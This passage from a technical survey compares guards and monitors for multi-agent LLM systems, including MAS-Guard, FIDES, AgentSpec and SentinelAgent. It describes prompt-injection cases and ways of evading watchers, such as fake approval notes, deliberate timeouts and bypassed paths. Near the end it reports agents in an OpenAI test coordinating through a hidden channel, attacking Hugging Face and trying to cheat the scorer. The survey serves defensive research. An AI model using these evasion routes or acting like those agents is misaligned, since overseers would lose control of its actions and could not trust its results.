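Between 67% and 95% of the removals hit a faulty agent, with early rounds counting for more. This rate doesn't measure how many of the faulty agents the system found. Correct removals also don't guarantee correct answers. The highest rate, 94.7%, came from FEVER, a fact-checking test, but the team of agents using GPT-3.5 still got only 35.3% of those questions right.

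With GPT-4o and one hostile agent, GUARDIAN beat an ordinary debate by about 2 to 27 percentage points, depending on the question set. It beat the DyLAN framework by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. DyLAN selects its agents during the run but has no special defence against attacks. Much of GUARDIAN's benefit may therefore come from dropping weak contributors, which DyLAN also does.

GUARDIAN detects anomalies rather than errors, so if three agents share a false belief and the fourth is right, the fourth may look anomalous. The method also suits debates better than the office task. GUARDIAN's agents all had the same role and answered the same question, so their replies were comparable. In the office task, the database agent and the mail agent do different work, so their messages ought to differ.

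He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, designed a detector for teams with different roles and tools. Here, the nodes are agents and tools, and the edges are messages and tool calls. Before the run, the system maps the interactions that the team's setup allows. During the run, it records those that actually happen and looks for anomalies at three levels:

- A node is anomalous if an agent or tool departs from its role, for example by using a tool it has no permission to use.
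- An edge is anomalous if a message carries something suspicious, such as a planted instruction.
- A path is anomalous if a sequence of steps matches a known route of attack, even when each step looks harmless.

A language model drafts the list of attack routes from the agents' roles and permissions, and security experts correct it. When a path matches a route on the list, SentinelAgent rechecks the path's nodes and edges with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

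He and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on two systems. One was an email assistant, in which a classifier sorts incoming mail and a responder answers routine messages. An attacker's email asked the assistant to forward a malicious link, and the responder did. The attack followed the same path as an ordinary automatic reply, so SentinelAgent couldn't detect it from the shape of the graph and had to judge the content. The office task has the same problem, because stolen records would travel the same route as the totals, from the database agent to the planner and then to the mail agent.

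The other system was Magentic-One. A user asked it to open a text file containing a false error message, which claimed that the file could only be read by running it as a program. The Orchestrator passed this claim on, and the program uploaded a file from the user's computer to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the chain from the file to the upload. That would help an investigator, but the study consists of two demonstrations with staged attacks and gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

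### MAS-Guard

MAS-Guard, the Oracle system that supplied the office task, combines checks inside each agent, which Kachuee and colleagues call "experts", with reviews of the messages between agents. One expert looks for attacks in the user's input, another looks for planted instructions in tool results, and a third checks whether the user's task calls for a proposed action. It skips only tools that the developer has explicitly marked as read-only.

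For the messages, the developer writes a charter for each role. The charter states the role's purpose, the message formats the role may send and receive, the content and topics it must avoid, and the capabilities it may use. A control plane, a program that manages the whole team, links each agent to its charter and lists which agents may send messages to which others.

In the office task, the checks would run as follows:

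1. The database returns the totals along with the planted instruction. An expert reads the result before the database agent does and blocks it if it recognises the attack.
2. The database agent sends its report to the planner. Ordinary code checks that this route is allowed, that the format is correct and that the agent is using only its permitted capabilities.
3. A language model compares the content of the message with the sender's and receiver's charters. It could stop individual salaries if the charters forbid them.
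4. The mail agent proposes to send the email. If this doesn't fit the user's task, an expert asks the user to confirm.

The strictest of the resulting responses applies. The third expert judges only the type of action, not whether the recipient is authorised or the other arguments are correct. The mail agent's charter therefore has to catch unauthorised recipients.

#### What each layer contributes

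Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with three models. The attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. For all three models, utility fell by at most 1.6 percentage points and stayed above the researchers' minimum.

They also switched the layers on and off with GPT-5.6-Terra. The overall rates count every attack equally, and more than half of the attacks come from two single-agent benchmarks. In one of these, OverThink, the attack makes the model waste effort on an irrelevant puzzle rather than take a harmful action. The last column therefore gives the rate for the four multi-agent benchmarks, calculated from their separate results and numbers of attacks.

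| Layers switched on | Attack success, all six benchmarks | Attack success, four team benchmarks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | about 14.0% |
| Fixed checks in code only | 26.4% | about 13.3% |
| Charter reviews by a language model only | 21.7% | about 5.5% |
| Local experts only | 7.8% | about 10.8% |
| Local experts and charter reviews | 5.1% | about 5.2% |
| All three | 4.8% | about 5.0% |

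Overall, the local experts appear to account for most of the improvement, but in the team benchmarks nearly all of it comes from the charter reviews. One attacker claimed to be the director of an online learning service and turned a request about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local experts and the fixed checks allowed the larger request because its format and tools were legitimate. The charter review blocked it because it went beyond the authorised task.

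The charters were unusually well informed. GPT-5.6-Sol, another model, wrote them using each benchmark's documentation and sample cases that weren't in the test. For ACIArena, a benchmark of attacks that spread between agents, the forbidden topics included the made-up private identity and credentials that the attacks try to steal. For AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, each case had its own charter listing allowed and forbidden data. To write charters this detailed, a real developer would have to know which data each task needs and which attacks to expect. The results show that a language model can enforce a detailed policy, but not how well it would enforce a vague or incomplete one.

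Charter reviews can also block legitimate work. In one harmless AgentLeak case, a review blocked an agent's request for a document as excessive data collection, although the request contained only authorised fields.

#### Comparison with other guards

The same tests, again with GPT-5.6-Terra, compared MAS-Guard with eight other defences. The floor for utility was 47.9%.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Utility |
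|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | Checks each agent and the messages between agents | 4.8% | 48.4% |
| FIDES | Keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter | Marks untrusted text as data | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| ToolSafe | Judges single actions | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| AgentDoG | Judges the trajectory so far | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | Judges the trajectory so far | 19.1% | 37.7% |
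| LlamaFirewall | Scans for injections, misaligned actions and unsafe code | 22.1% | 48.5% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after untrusted text | 26.3% | 50.1% |
| ACI-Sentinel | Removes irrelevant parts of an agent's answer | 27.8% | 47.2% |

The defences that came closest to MAS-Guard in stopping attacks all fell below the utility floor. AgentDoG halved both the attack success rate and utility. In one case, it blocked a harmless web search for the Zodiac killer's name, and the agent then gave no answer.

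The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rivals. None of them received the charters, which contained a lot of information about what each task allowed. In most of the tests, the harness also blocked whatever ToolSafe flagged, although Mou and colleagues had found that returning ToolSafe's feedback to the agent preserved much more utility.

MAS-Guard's own utility figures also leave out legitimate tasks that fail during an attack, because they come only from runs without one. In one attacked run, MAS-Guard blocked the user's whole message because someone had added a malicious instruction to it, which stopped both the attack and the research task the user had asked for. The researchers also didn't simulate users answering requests for confirmation, so the harness withheld any action that needed it. With real users, some attacks might succeed because a person approves them, and some legitimate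 actions would go ahead after a short delay.

### Is the watcher independent?

Adding a watcher helps most if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agents it watches. The chance that a harmful action gets through is

*P*(the agent fails) × *P*(the watcher misses it, given that the agent failed)

Suppose planted instructions fool an agent 20% of the time and would fool the watcher 20% of the time too. If these errors are independent, 4% of the attacks get through. If the same instructions fool both, 20% get through, the same share as without a watcher. A watcher's accuracy in cases where the agents have already gone wrong is therefore more informative than its average accuracy.

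#### The same model

Two copies of a model have the same training, so an argument that persuades one may well persuade the other. The Guardian Agent apparently used the same model as the agents it watched, and it reduced attacks by 27% to 63%. MAS-Guard's experts use a separate model, Gemma 4, regardless of which model the agents use. The full system reduced attacks by 72% to 86%.

That difference is in the expected direction, but it isn't good evidence for using separate models. The two systems faced different attacks, and MAS-Guard also had charters, fixed checks and carefully tuned prompts. A proper test would change only the watcher's model. A different model isn't necessarily independent either, since developers train many models on similar text.

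#### The same misleading context

A watcher built on a very different model can still reach the same wrong conclusion from the same false information. If the database agent invents plausible totals, the watcher can't detect this from the agent's report alone and needs the database's actual output.

A hostile agent can also prepare the context so that a later attack looks normal. In one BAD-ACTS run, the attacker's goal was to get an image of a guru who knows all the answers into a financial article. The hostile chief editor chose "the psychology of market gurus" as the topic, so the image seemed natural when another agent generated it. A watcher that had read every message would have found a good reason for the image. Comparing it with the user's request wouldn't have helped either, because the user had only asked for an article.

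In the office task, the user's request is specific enough to help the watcher, if the watcher still has it. MAS-Guard's experts keep at most the latest 16 messages, so the original request could drop out in a longer run. An expert would then have to judge the user's intention from the agents' later messages. Storing the request separately and showing it to the watcher every time would avoid this.

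Showing the watcher the raw database output is the best protection against an invented total, but it also exposes the watcher to the instruction the attacker planted there. A watcher that reads only short summaries is less exposed to planted text but easier to deceive about the facts.

#### A watcher that an attacker takes over

An attacker could plant text in a database to deceive the watcher, for example a claim that the security team has already approved the transfer. In their paper on SentinelAgent, He and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised it, but acknowledge that its language model is open to hostile input. In BAD-ACTS, the hostile agents' prompts don't mention the guardian, so the results don't show what would happen if the attackers tried to deceive it.

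The harm a compromised watcher can do depends on its powers. The Guardian Agent can only allow a message or end the run. An attacker who controlled it could let other attacks through or stop the team from working, but couldn't use it to send an email. Inspector rewrites messages, so an attacker could use it to insert errors into the whole team's work. The doctor agent in PsySafe rewrites system prompts, which would give an attacker control over any agent that failed the test. Broader repair powers let a compromised watcher do more damage, which is a safety reason to limit watchers to giving a verdict and leave the repair to another part of the system.

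GUARDIAN's neural network only measures how unusual a reply is, so it can't follow instructions in the text. An attacker could still try to evade it by imitating the other agents' writing style.

MAS-Guard also depends on the software that carries the messages. Kachuee and colleagues assume that this orchestration layer is trustworthy and that the guardrail can observe and interrupt everything passing through it. The layer is part of the harness, separate from any planner or orchestrator agent, which they assume may be compromised. If an attacker controls the harness, messages can bypass the checks or arrive altered.

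A watcher can also fail by being slow. In the experiments, the control plane had 45 seconds to check each event. If the time runs out, MAS-Guard cancels the remaining checks, records the timeout and lets the event through. An attacker might therefore try to delay the watcher instead of persuading it, much as OverThink's attacks make a model do unnecessary work. Limits on the length of the experts' answers make such delays harder to cause. The deadline is optional, and without one, the email would wait until the checks finished.

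## Fixed rules, model judgement and what each can guarantee

Some guards, such as TS-Guard and the Guardian Agent, use a model to judge an action from the evidence. Others enforce a rule with ordinary code, which tests a fixed condition and always returns the same result for the same input. An enforcing guard can therefore guarantee something about a particular action, but only within the limits of its rule.

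Many guards combine fixed rules with model judgement. GuardAgent decides by running code, but a model writes new code for each request. ShieldAgent has its rules before the run begins, but relies on a model to apply them. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into fixed checks, classes both as systems that keep a model in the enforcement loop. VeriGuard, which *NOMOS* also discusses, proves its policy code correct in advance, then uses a model during the run to match the agent's data to the code's inputs. If that model picks the wrong email address, the proven code will check the wrong address.

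A rule in the agent's own prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on such rules "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever code could enforce the same policy.

### A rule for the office task

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small programming language for safety rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. The following rule, written for the office task, covers the recipient of the email:

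```
rule @confirm_recipient
trigger
    send_email
check
    !recipient_matches_request
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the mail agent calls the mail tool, the harness pauses and runs `recipient_matches_request`, a Python function the developer wrote. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the function returns false, the user has to approve the email before it goes out.

Most of the difficulty lies in that function. A simple version could look up the name from the user's request in the staff directory and return true only if exactly one employee matches and the email is addressed to that person. If two colleagues share the surname, the function returns false and the user chooses between them. The same rule stops an email to a stranger whose address came from a planted instruction. But if the user asks to email "whoever runs payroll", the lookup finds nobody, and the user has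 to approve the email even if the address is correct.

The developer would need a separate rule to stop emails that contain individual salaries. AgentSpec applies a rule only if all its conditions are true, so a single rule with both conditions would allow salaries to go to the right person and totals to go to the wrong one.

An AgentSpec rule can also stop the task, run a set action or tell the agent's model to reconsider. The last option hands the decision back to a model, so even an AgentSpec rule isn't always enforced by code alone. Besides tool calls, a change in the environment or the agent's attempt to finish can trigger a rule. In the case of the temporary database access that no agent closed, a rule could check the permissions when the agent tries to finish and then close the access.

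Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec with 25 hand-written rules on RedCode's risky programming tasks. In two of the 25 categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw the agent had been told to include. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (about 91%), but the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazard tested, and the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so these results show how well rules stop dangers that someone has already described.

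When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some rules covered only the files named in the examples. For the household tasks, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A person can find such a mistake by reading the rule, but a mistake in a model's judgement is harder to find. Checking the conditions took under three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

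### FIDES and labels on data

AgentSpec's email rule checks the recipient but not where the address came from. Information-flow control tracks that origin by labelling data and restricting what the system may do with data that carries a given label. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, even if its content looks harmless.

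*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system with two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted or whether an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label records who may read it. Labels carry over when the system combines data, so a text that draws on any untrusted source is untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cleo may read another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both.

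These labels create a problem for an ordinary agent. Once an untrusted database result enters the model's context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would block the email. FIDES avoids this by keeping the untrusted text out of the context. Costa and colleagues designed it for a single planner that calls the tools itself, so in the office task it would work as follows:

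1. The planner reads the user's request, which is trusted, and queries the database.
2. The database returns the totals along with the planted instruction. The harness labels the result untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a separate, isolated model to summarise the variable's contents. This model reads the planted instruction but has no tools with which to obey it. The harness stores the summary in a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
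4. The planner calls the mail tool with the recipient from the user's request and the name of the second variable as the body.
5. Code checks that the decision to send the email and the choice of recipient both came from trusted data, and that the recipient may read the contents. The harness then inserts the summary and sends it.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. For example, the user might want an email sent only if a department is over budget. The isolated model can then return a plain yes or no. A planted instruction might turn a "no" into a "yes", but it can't put a stranger's address in that answer. The developer decides whether the policy should allow this much influence from untrusted data.

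With GPT-4o in AgentDojo, an ordinary planner fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for 21 when the researchers switched off the policy checks, since the planner could still choose to open an untrusted variable, and for none with the checks on. The researchers didn't count attacks that the policies allow, such as getting the agent to send a Slack message without a link in it, so zero means that no attack broke the policies. The checks had a large effect on legitimate work:

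| Environment | Ordinary planner, no policy checks | Ordinary planner with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average (calculated) | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner under the same policies, and 16 points more with o1. But with GPT-4o, it completed about 34 points fewer than an unprotected planner. Some of this loss comes from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, which a newer model should handle better. The rest is intended, because some tasks require the behaviour FIDES exists to prevent. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

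The guarantee also depends on correct labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real developer wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would use.

Even with perfect labels, a planted instruction could make the isolated model write an empty or false summary, because the policy lets the body of the email come from untrusted data. Information can also leak through the agent's choices. If the agent emails a department only when its pay bill exceeds a limit, anyone who notices the email learns something about the figures. FIDES also doesn't prevent poor decisions. In one banking task, the agent changed the user's password because a payment was large, without reading what the payment was for. The policy allowed the change because the agent had used only trusted data.

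In a team, the loss of utility also depends on the layout. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that some features of the agent network correlated very strongly with this loss, and that denser systems lost less. Developers who build a team by hand control its connections and decide which agent gets which tool, so they can take this into account.

### How many requirements can code enforce?

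Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, first reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, looking for safety requirements precise enough to test. In 61% of the benchmarks, the agent received no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". Only seven had requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions.

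The researchers then examined three sets of requirements in detail. Two came from existing benchmarks: τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings, and CAR-bench, in which it acts as a car's voice assistant. For the third, they had language models write a policy and analyse possible hazards for MedAgentBench, a test with medical records. After they removed sentences that didn't state a requirement for the agent, 126 requirements remained. Code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%.

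Of those 93 requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's arguments, requiring a confirmation or using a fixed template for a reply. A typical check confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five, all medical, needed information-flow control or rules about the order of events.

The requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups:

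- The agent's tone, such as staying neutral.
- A ban on made-up information.
- Some conversational procedures, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details.
- Requirements that depend on common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it.

A developer can sometimes replace a vague requirement with a cruder one that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". However, this rule would also block compensation for a customer who asks for their money back in any other words.

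The next table compares agents with and without these guardrails. The agents had the full policy in their prompts in both cases.

| Test and model | Requirements code could enforce | Runs that broke one, without guardrails | Tasks completed: without / with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% / 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% / 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% / 72% |
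| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% / 67% |

With the guardrails on, the violation rate was zero by definition, because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The effect on utility is more informative. Completion rose in every row, though the τ²-Bench gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the agents did better because each blocked call returned an explanation they could use to try something else. FIDES lost much more utility, but it was defending against planted instructions, while many of these rules only kept the agent from making mistakes.

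The 74% figure applies to agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across tasks. Even in the medical test, the researchers left out ten rules that code could have enforced, because they lacked the expertise to write them. One such rule would have needed the right dosage units for each drug.

Code can also catch some made-up information. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent had received. This caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. A statistical monitor trained on healthy runs caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. In the office task, such a check would catch totals that the database agent invented after its query timed out. It wouldn't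 catch an invented explanation for the totals, or a wrong figure in the database itself.

### What a rule can guarantee

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies a guard can enforce perfectly. A perfect guard lets no violation through and never changes a run that would have complied. Ray proves that this is possible only if two conditions hold:

1. Every violation happens at a definite step, so that the guard can block that step.
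2. A program can determine, from the actions so far and the available facts, whether the next action would be a violation.

Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. A daily limit on payments to each person meets both conditions, because the guard only has to keep a running total. A ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission also meets them. For a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, the guard can look up the recipient, but deciding whether the text contains personal data takes judgement. The result therefore doesn't apply to this ban unless something always makes that decision correctly.

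The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment fails the first condition, because the guard can't know whether the confirmation will come when the agent proposes the payment. If the guard allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. The rule about closing the temporary database access needs a deadline for the same reason.

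The proof assumes that the facts are correct and that the guard checks every action before it takes effect. It also assumes that a block only stops the action, but in practice an agent may respond to a block by trying something else.

Ray also shows that if a rule language is expressive enough, no program can determine for every set of rules whether those rules would ever block anything. A simpler language avoids this problem and can still express spending limits, quotas and withdrawn permissions.

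### The trade-off for a guard that judges

Two rates describe the errors of a judging guard:

miss rate = violations the guard allows / all violations

false-block rate = legitimate actions the guard blocks / all legitimate actions

Many judges give each action a risk score, and the harness blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful actions through but blocks more legitimate ones. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, which implies that for any given rate of missed harmful actions, the rate of wrongly blocked legitimate actions has a minimum. A better prompt or a panel of judges may get closer to this minimum, but can't go below it without more information.

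More information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray gave judges pairs of identical tool calls, one instructed by the user and the other, unauthorised, by a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher score in almost every pair. A 3-billion-parameter model usually gave both calls the same score.

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. In a set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the legitimate calls. On tasks from AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' requests. Llama Guard 3 was built to recognise harmful content, and an attacker's instruction to make a payment can look like ordinary work. In the AgentDojo test, it also received only the text of each instruction, without being told who wrote it. There were only 35 injected instructions,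 so the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 38% to 70%.

A developer can choose the threshold by testing the judge on known violations. Ray proves that this can keep the average risk of an unsafe run below a chosen limit, if the known violations resemble later ones. But a guard can meet the limit and still block too many legitimate requests to be useful. When Ray set the limit at 5%, all 23 judges in the test had to block everything, because there were too few known violations to justify any other threshold. With a limit of 10%, one of the better judges missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

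Attackers can also break the assumption that new violations resemble old ones. Ray added a short note to each violation claiming that an administrator had already approved it. The share of violations missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges.

Tests on fixed examples don't measure how the agent reacts to a block. In 949 live AgentDojo runs, one judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. But it also blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a smaller set of paired runs, five attacks succeeded only when the guard was on, because a block had led the agent to act differently.

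### Fifty checks in one run

Small error rates add up over a run, as the estimate for TS-Guard showed. Suppose, for illustration, that each check has a 1% chance of a false block and a run has 50 independent checks. About 39% of harmless runs would then be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.99^50).

Errors within a run are rarely independent. If a word in the user's request triggers the guard, it may wrongly block every step that follows. With an average of half a false block per 50-action run, the share of runs interrupted can range from 1%, if the guard blocks either all the actions in a run or none, to 50%, if no run has more than one false block. If affected runs have five false blocks each, 10% of runs are interrupted.

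Clustered errors therefore interrupt fewer runs, but they repeatedly affect the same kinds of work. A payroll department might find the system almost unusable while everyone else rarely notices the guard. The overall false-block rate would not show this, so a developer should also measure the rate for each type of task.

A second guard adds less protection when it makes the same errors as the first, as when the same instructions fool both, but it also adds fewer false blocks. If either of two guards can block an action and each wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate actions, together they wrongly block almost 10% if their errors are independent, and 5% if they always make the same errors.

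### The case for rules and the case for judgement

The main argument for rules is that people can read them, test them and predict what they will do. An attacker also can't change a rule's decision through persuasion. The false note about an administrator's approval fooled many of Ray's judges, but it would have no effect on a payment limit. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) makes the same point about rules that run outside the model's context, and its system blocks the agent's actions if the rule engine fails.

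Supporters of model judgement can reply that an attacker may find a way around a fixed rule, and that, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness." Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives the example of a command that stores the name of the delete program under another name and then runs it, which a rule that searches for the usual delete command would miss. In the office task, a rule that looks for a column called "salary" would miss the same figures in a column called "comp".

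Defenders of fixed rules reply that developers can repair a rule, and the repair lasts. AgentTrust, for example, undoes nine kinds of disguise before it applies its 170 rules. It gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 realistic scenarios, but Yang had already patched the rules, so the figure doesn't show how well they would work against a new disguise.

The case for model judgement is stronger when the danger lies in what an action means. For example, MAS-Guard's fixed checks added little once its model-based checks were in place. The fixed checks also allowed a request for every student's records, but a charter review blocked it.

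A developer could try to turn that meaning into something code can measure. For example, the office team could have a rule against emailing totals for fewer than five people. This rule is easy to check and protects a department with a single employee. But it still allows the pair of emails that together reveal a manager's salary, as long as both groups have at least five people. A judge that reads both emails might notice the problem. A more elaborate rule could compare the groups, but someone would have to anticipate the problem first.

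Models can also help before the run, when mistakes are easier to correct. In *Autoformalization*, a model checks whether draft rules fit the user's intent, because strict rules interfered with legitimate work in field tests. A person can then inspect the finished rules, and no model has to interpret them during the run.

AgentTrust combines fixed rules with model judgement during the run. It applies the rules first and uses a model to judge only the cases they leave uncertain. The harness keeps the more severe of the two verdicts, so a deceived model can't override a stricter verdict from the rules. If the model is unavailable, the system flags the case for review, whereas MAS-Guard lets an event through when its checks time out.

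However, if AgentTrust's rules allow an action outright, the judge never examines it. An unforeseen danger that matches no rule can therefore pass unexamined, even though catching such dangers is a main reason for having a judge. In the office task, the developer could avoid this by sending every outgoing email to the judge, including those the rules allow. That would bring back the judge's false blocks, but only for emails, which can't be taken back once sent.

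## Coverage: what it means, how it is measured and which gaps surveys report

A guard can score well in tests and still miss most of the failures in a real system, because many of them never reach it. Coverage is the share of relevant failures that a guard stops. A failure counts as covered only if four conditions all hold:

1. The event reaches the check.
2. The guard's policy includes that kind of event.
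3. The guard's verdict is right.
4. The response comes in time to prevent the harm.

In the office task, a check on the mail tool never receives a file that the database agent copies to a shared folder. A guard that looks only for planted instructions receives the email to the wrong colleague, but its policy doesn't cover mixed-up surnames. A guard that checks recipients may still mistake one colleague for the other. A check on the final reply may detect the mistake, but only after the email has been sent.

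As an invented example, suppose a team of agents produces 100 unsafe events. The check receives 80 of them. Its policy includes 75% of those 80, which leaves 60, and the guard flags 85% of the 60, which makes 51:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.51

Coverage is 51% if the harness stops all 51 in time, and about 46% if it stops nine in ten of them.

This guard's test results would probably show the 85%, because most benchmarks test a guard on the kind of event it was built for and score its verdicts. A perfect judge in the same position would still catch only 60 of the 100 events. Adding a second guard at the same point, with the same policy and independent errors, would raise the number flagged from 51 to about 59. Neither change would catch the 20 events that bypass the check, which need a check somewhere else.

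Researchers also use "coverage" for single parts of this chain. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) use it in *guardscope* for the first condition, whether an action crosses a point where a control could evaluate it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of a system's safety requirements that a rule language can express, which is closer to the second condition. A product may therefore have "full coverage" in one sense and very little in the other.

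### Which actions reach a check

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, grouped into nine families. The families include calls to remote tool servers, programs that the harness starts, direct network connections, work handed to another agent and work scheduled for later. The researchers then work out which paths a control can check from each of eight placements, counting "no control" as one of the eight.

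An action is "checked" if it passes through the control, "prevented" if a fixed barrier, such as a block on network traffic, stops it regardless of the policy, and "bypassed" if neither happens. The result for some combinations depends on how the developer has connected the system, so the table counts only paths that a placement always checks. A gateway is a program that outgoing tool requests pass through. The kernel is the core of the operating system and carries out file, network and process operations for other programs.

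| Placement | Paths always checked, out of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | The content of each request |
| The same gateway with a network block | 1, and the block prevents 1 more | The content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers with a network block | 3, and the block prevents 1 more | The content of each request |
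| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Permission system and gateway | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session and request |
| Rule engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Low-level operations, such as which file a process opened |

Five of the 15 paths escape every placement except the kernel. Each belongs to a different family, so the developer can't close them all by restricting one kind of action. Combining the other placements gives the controls more detail to read but still doesn't cover these five paths.

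Combining placements can add coverage, so Toyoda and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it adds none. By their own analysis, a gateway misses programs that the harness starts, but the harness's permission system checks them. The permission system misses direct connections, which a network block prevents. A developer who used both the permission system and a network block would cover more paths than with either alone.

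Kernel controls have the opposite weakness, because they cover most paths but capture little about what each action means. In the office task, a kernel control could record that a process read a file and then contacted the mail server, but not that the file contained salaries or that the user had asked only for totals. Kernel controls also record activity from programs unrelated to the agents. The only path they always miss is a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory. The harness's own permission system can check that tool, so the two complement each other.

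#### Comparing the log with what happened

A control's own log can't show what the control missed. Toyoda and colleagues therefore ran a separate sensor in the kernel and compared the sensor's record with the log. They replayed the same 15 test actions under each placement, without a language model choosing the actions. Each run started only after the control had refused a forbidden action, because a control that was still starting up would have looked like a gap in coverage.

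Together, the permission system and gateway evaluated all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. The kernel control, ActPlane, evaluated seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and blocking one. It missed all seven tool calls because it monitors only certain operations, although a kernel control could in principle have detected them. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers mention.

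The 15 test actions exercised only four of the 15 paths. The results matched the analysis on those four, but the table's entries for the other 11 are based only on reasoning. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete.

The number of paths a gateway checks is a poor measure of how many events it receives. If an office team used only remote tool servers, a gateway that checks one path could receive everything the team does. A coding agent that starts programs and opens its own connections would bypass the same gateway many times an hour. To replace the invented 80% with a real figure, a developer would have to count how often the agents use each path.

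Toyoda and colleagues analyse one agent and its harness, and suggest that developers can apply the analysis to each agent in a team. But when one agent hands work to another, the checks at every placement between "no control" and the kernel apply to that work only if the second agent shares or inherits them. A hand-built team delegates constantly, so its developer has to confirm that each worker does.

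Most existing products run at points where they can check few paths. Gateways are the largest group in the researchers' classification, and ActPlane is the only system that enforces rules in the kernel. The researchers put AgentSpec, FIDES and LlamaFirewall in the group that always checks five paths, but they relied on documentation and didn't test these systems.

### A message board between isolated agents

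In July 2026, many agents found a channel their developer wasn't watching. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own sandbox and was meant to work alone, but they all installed software packages through the same internal service. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could cheat it. Many had received impossible tasks.

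These agents weren't a hand-built team, since nobody intended them to cooperate. But the members of a hand-built team often share a file store or database, and can leave each other notes there too. A guard that checks only the official message routes would miss those notes. MAS-Guard, for example, assumes that everything the agents send each other passes through software it can observe.

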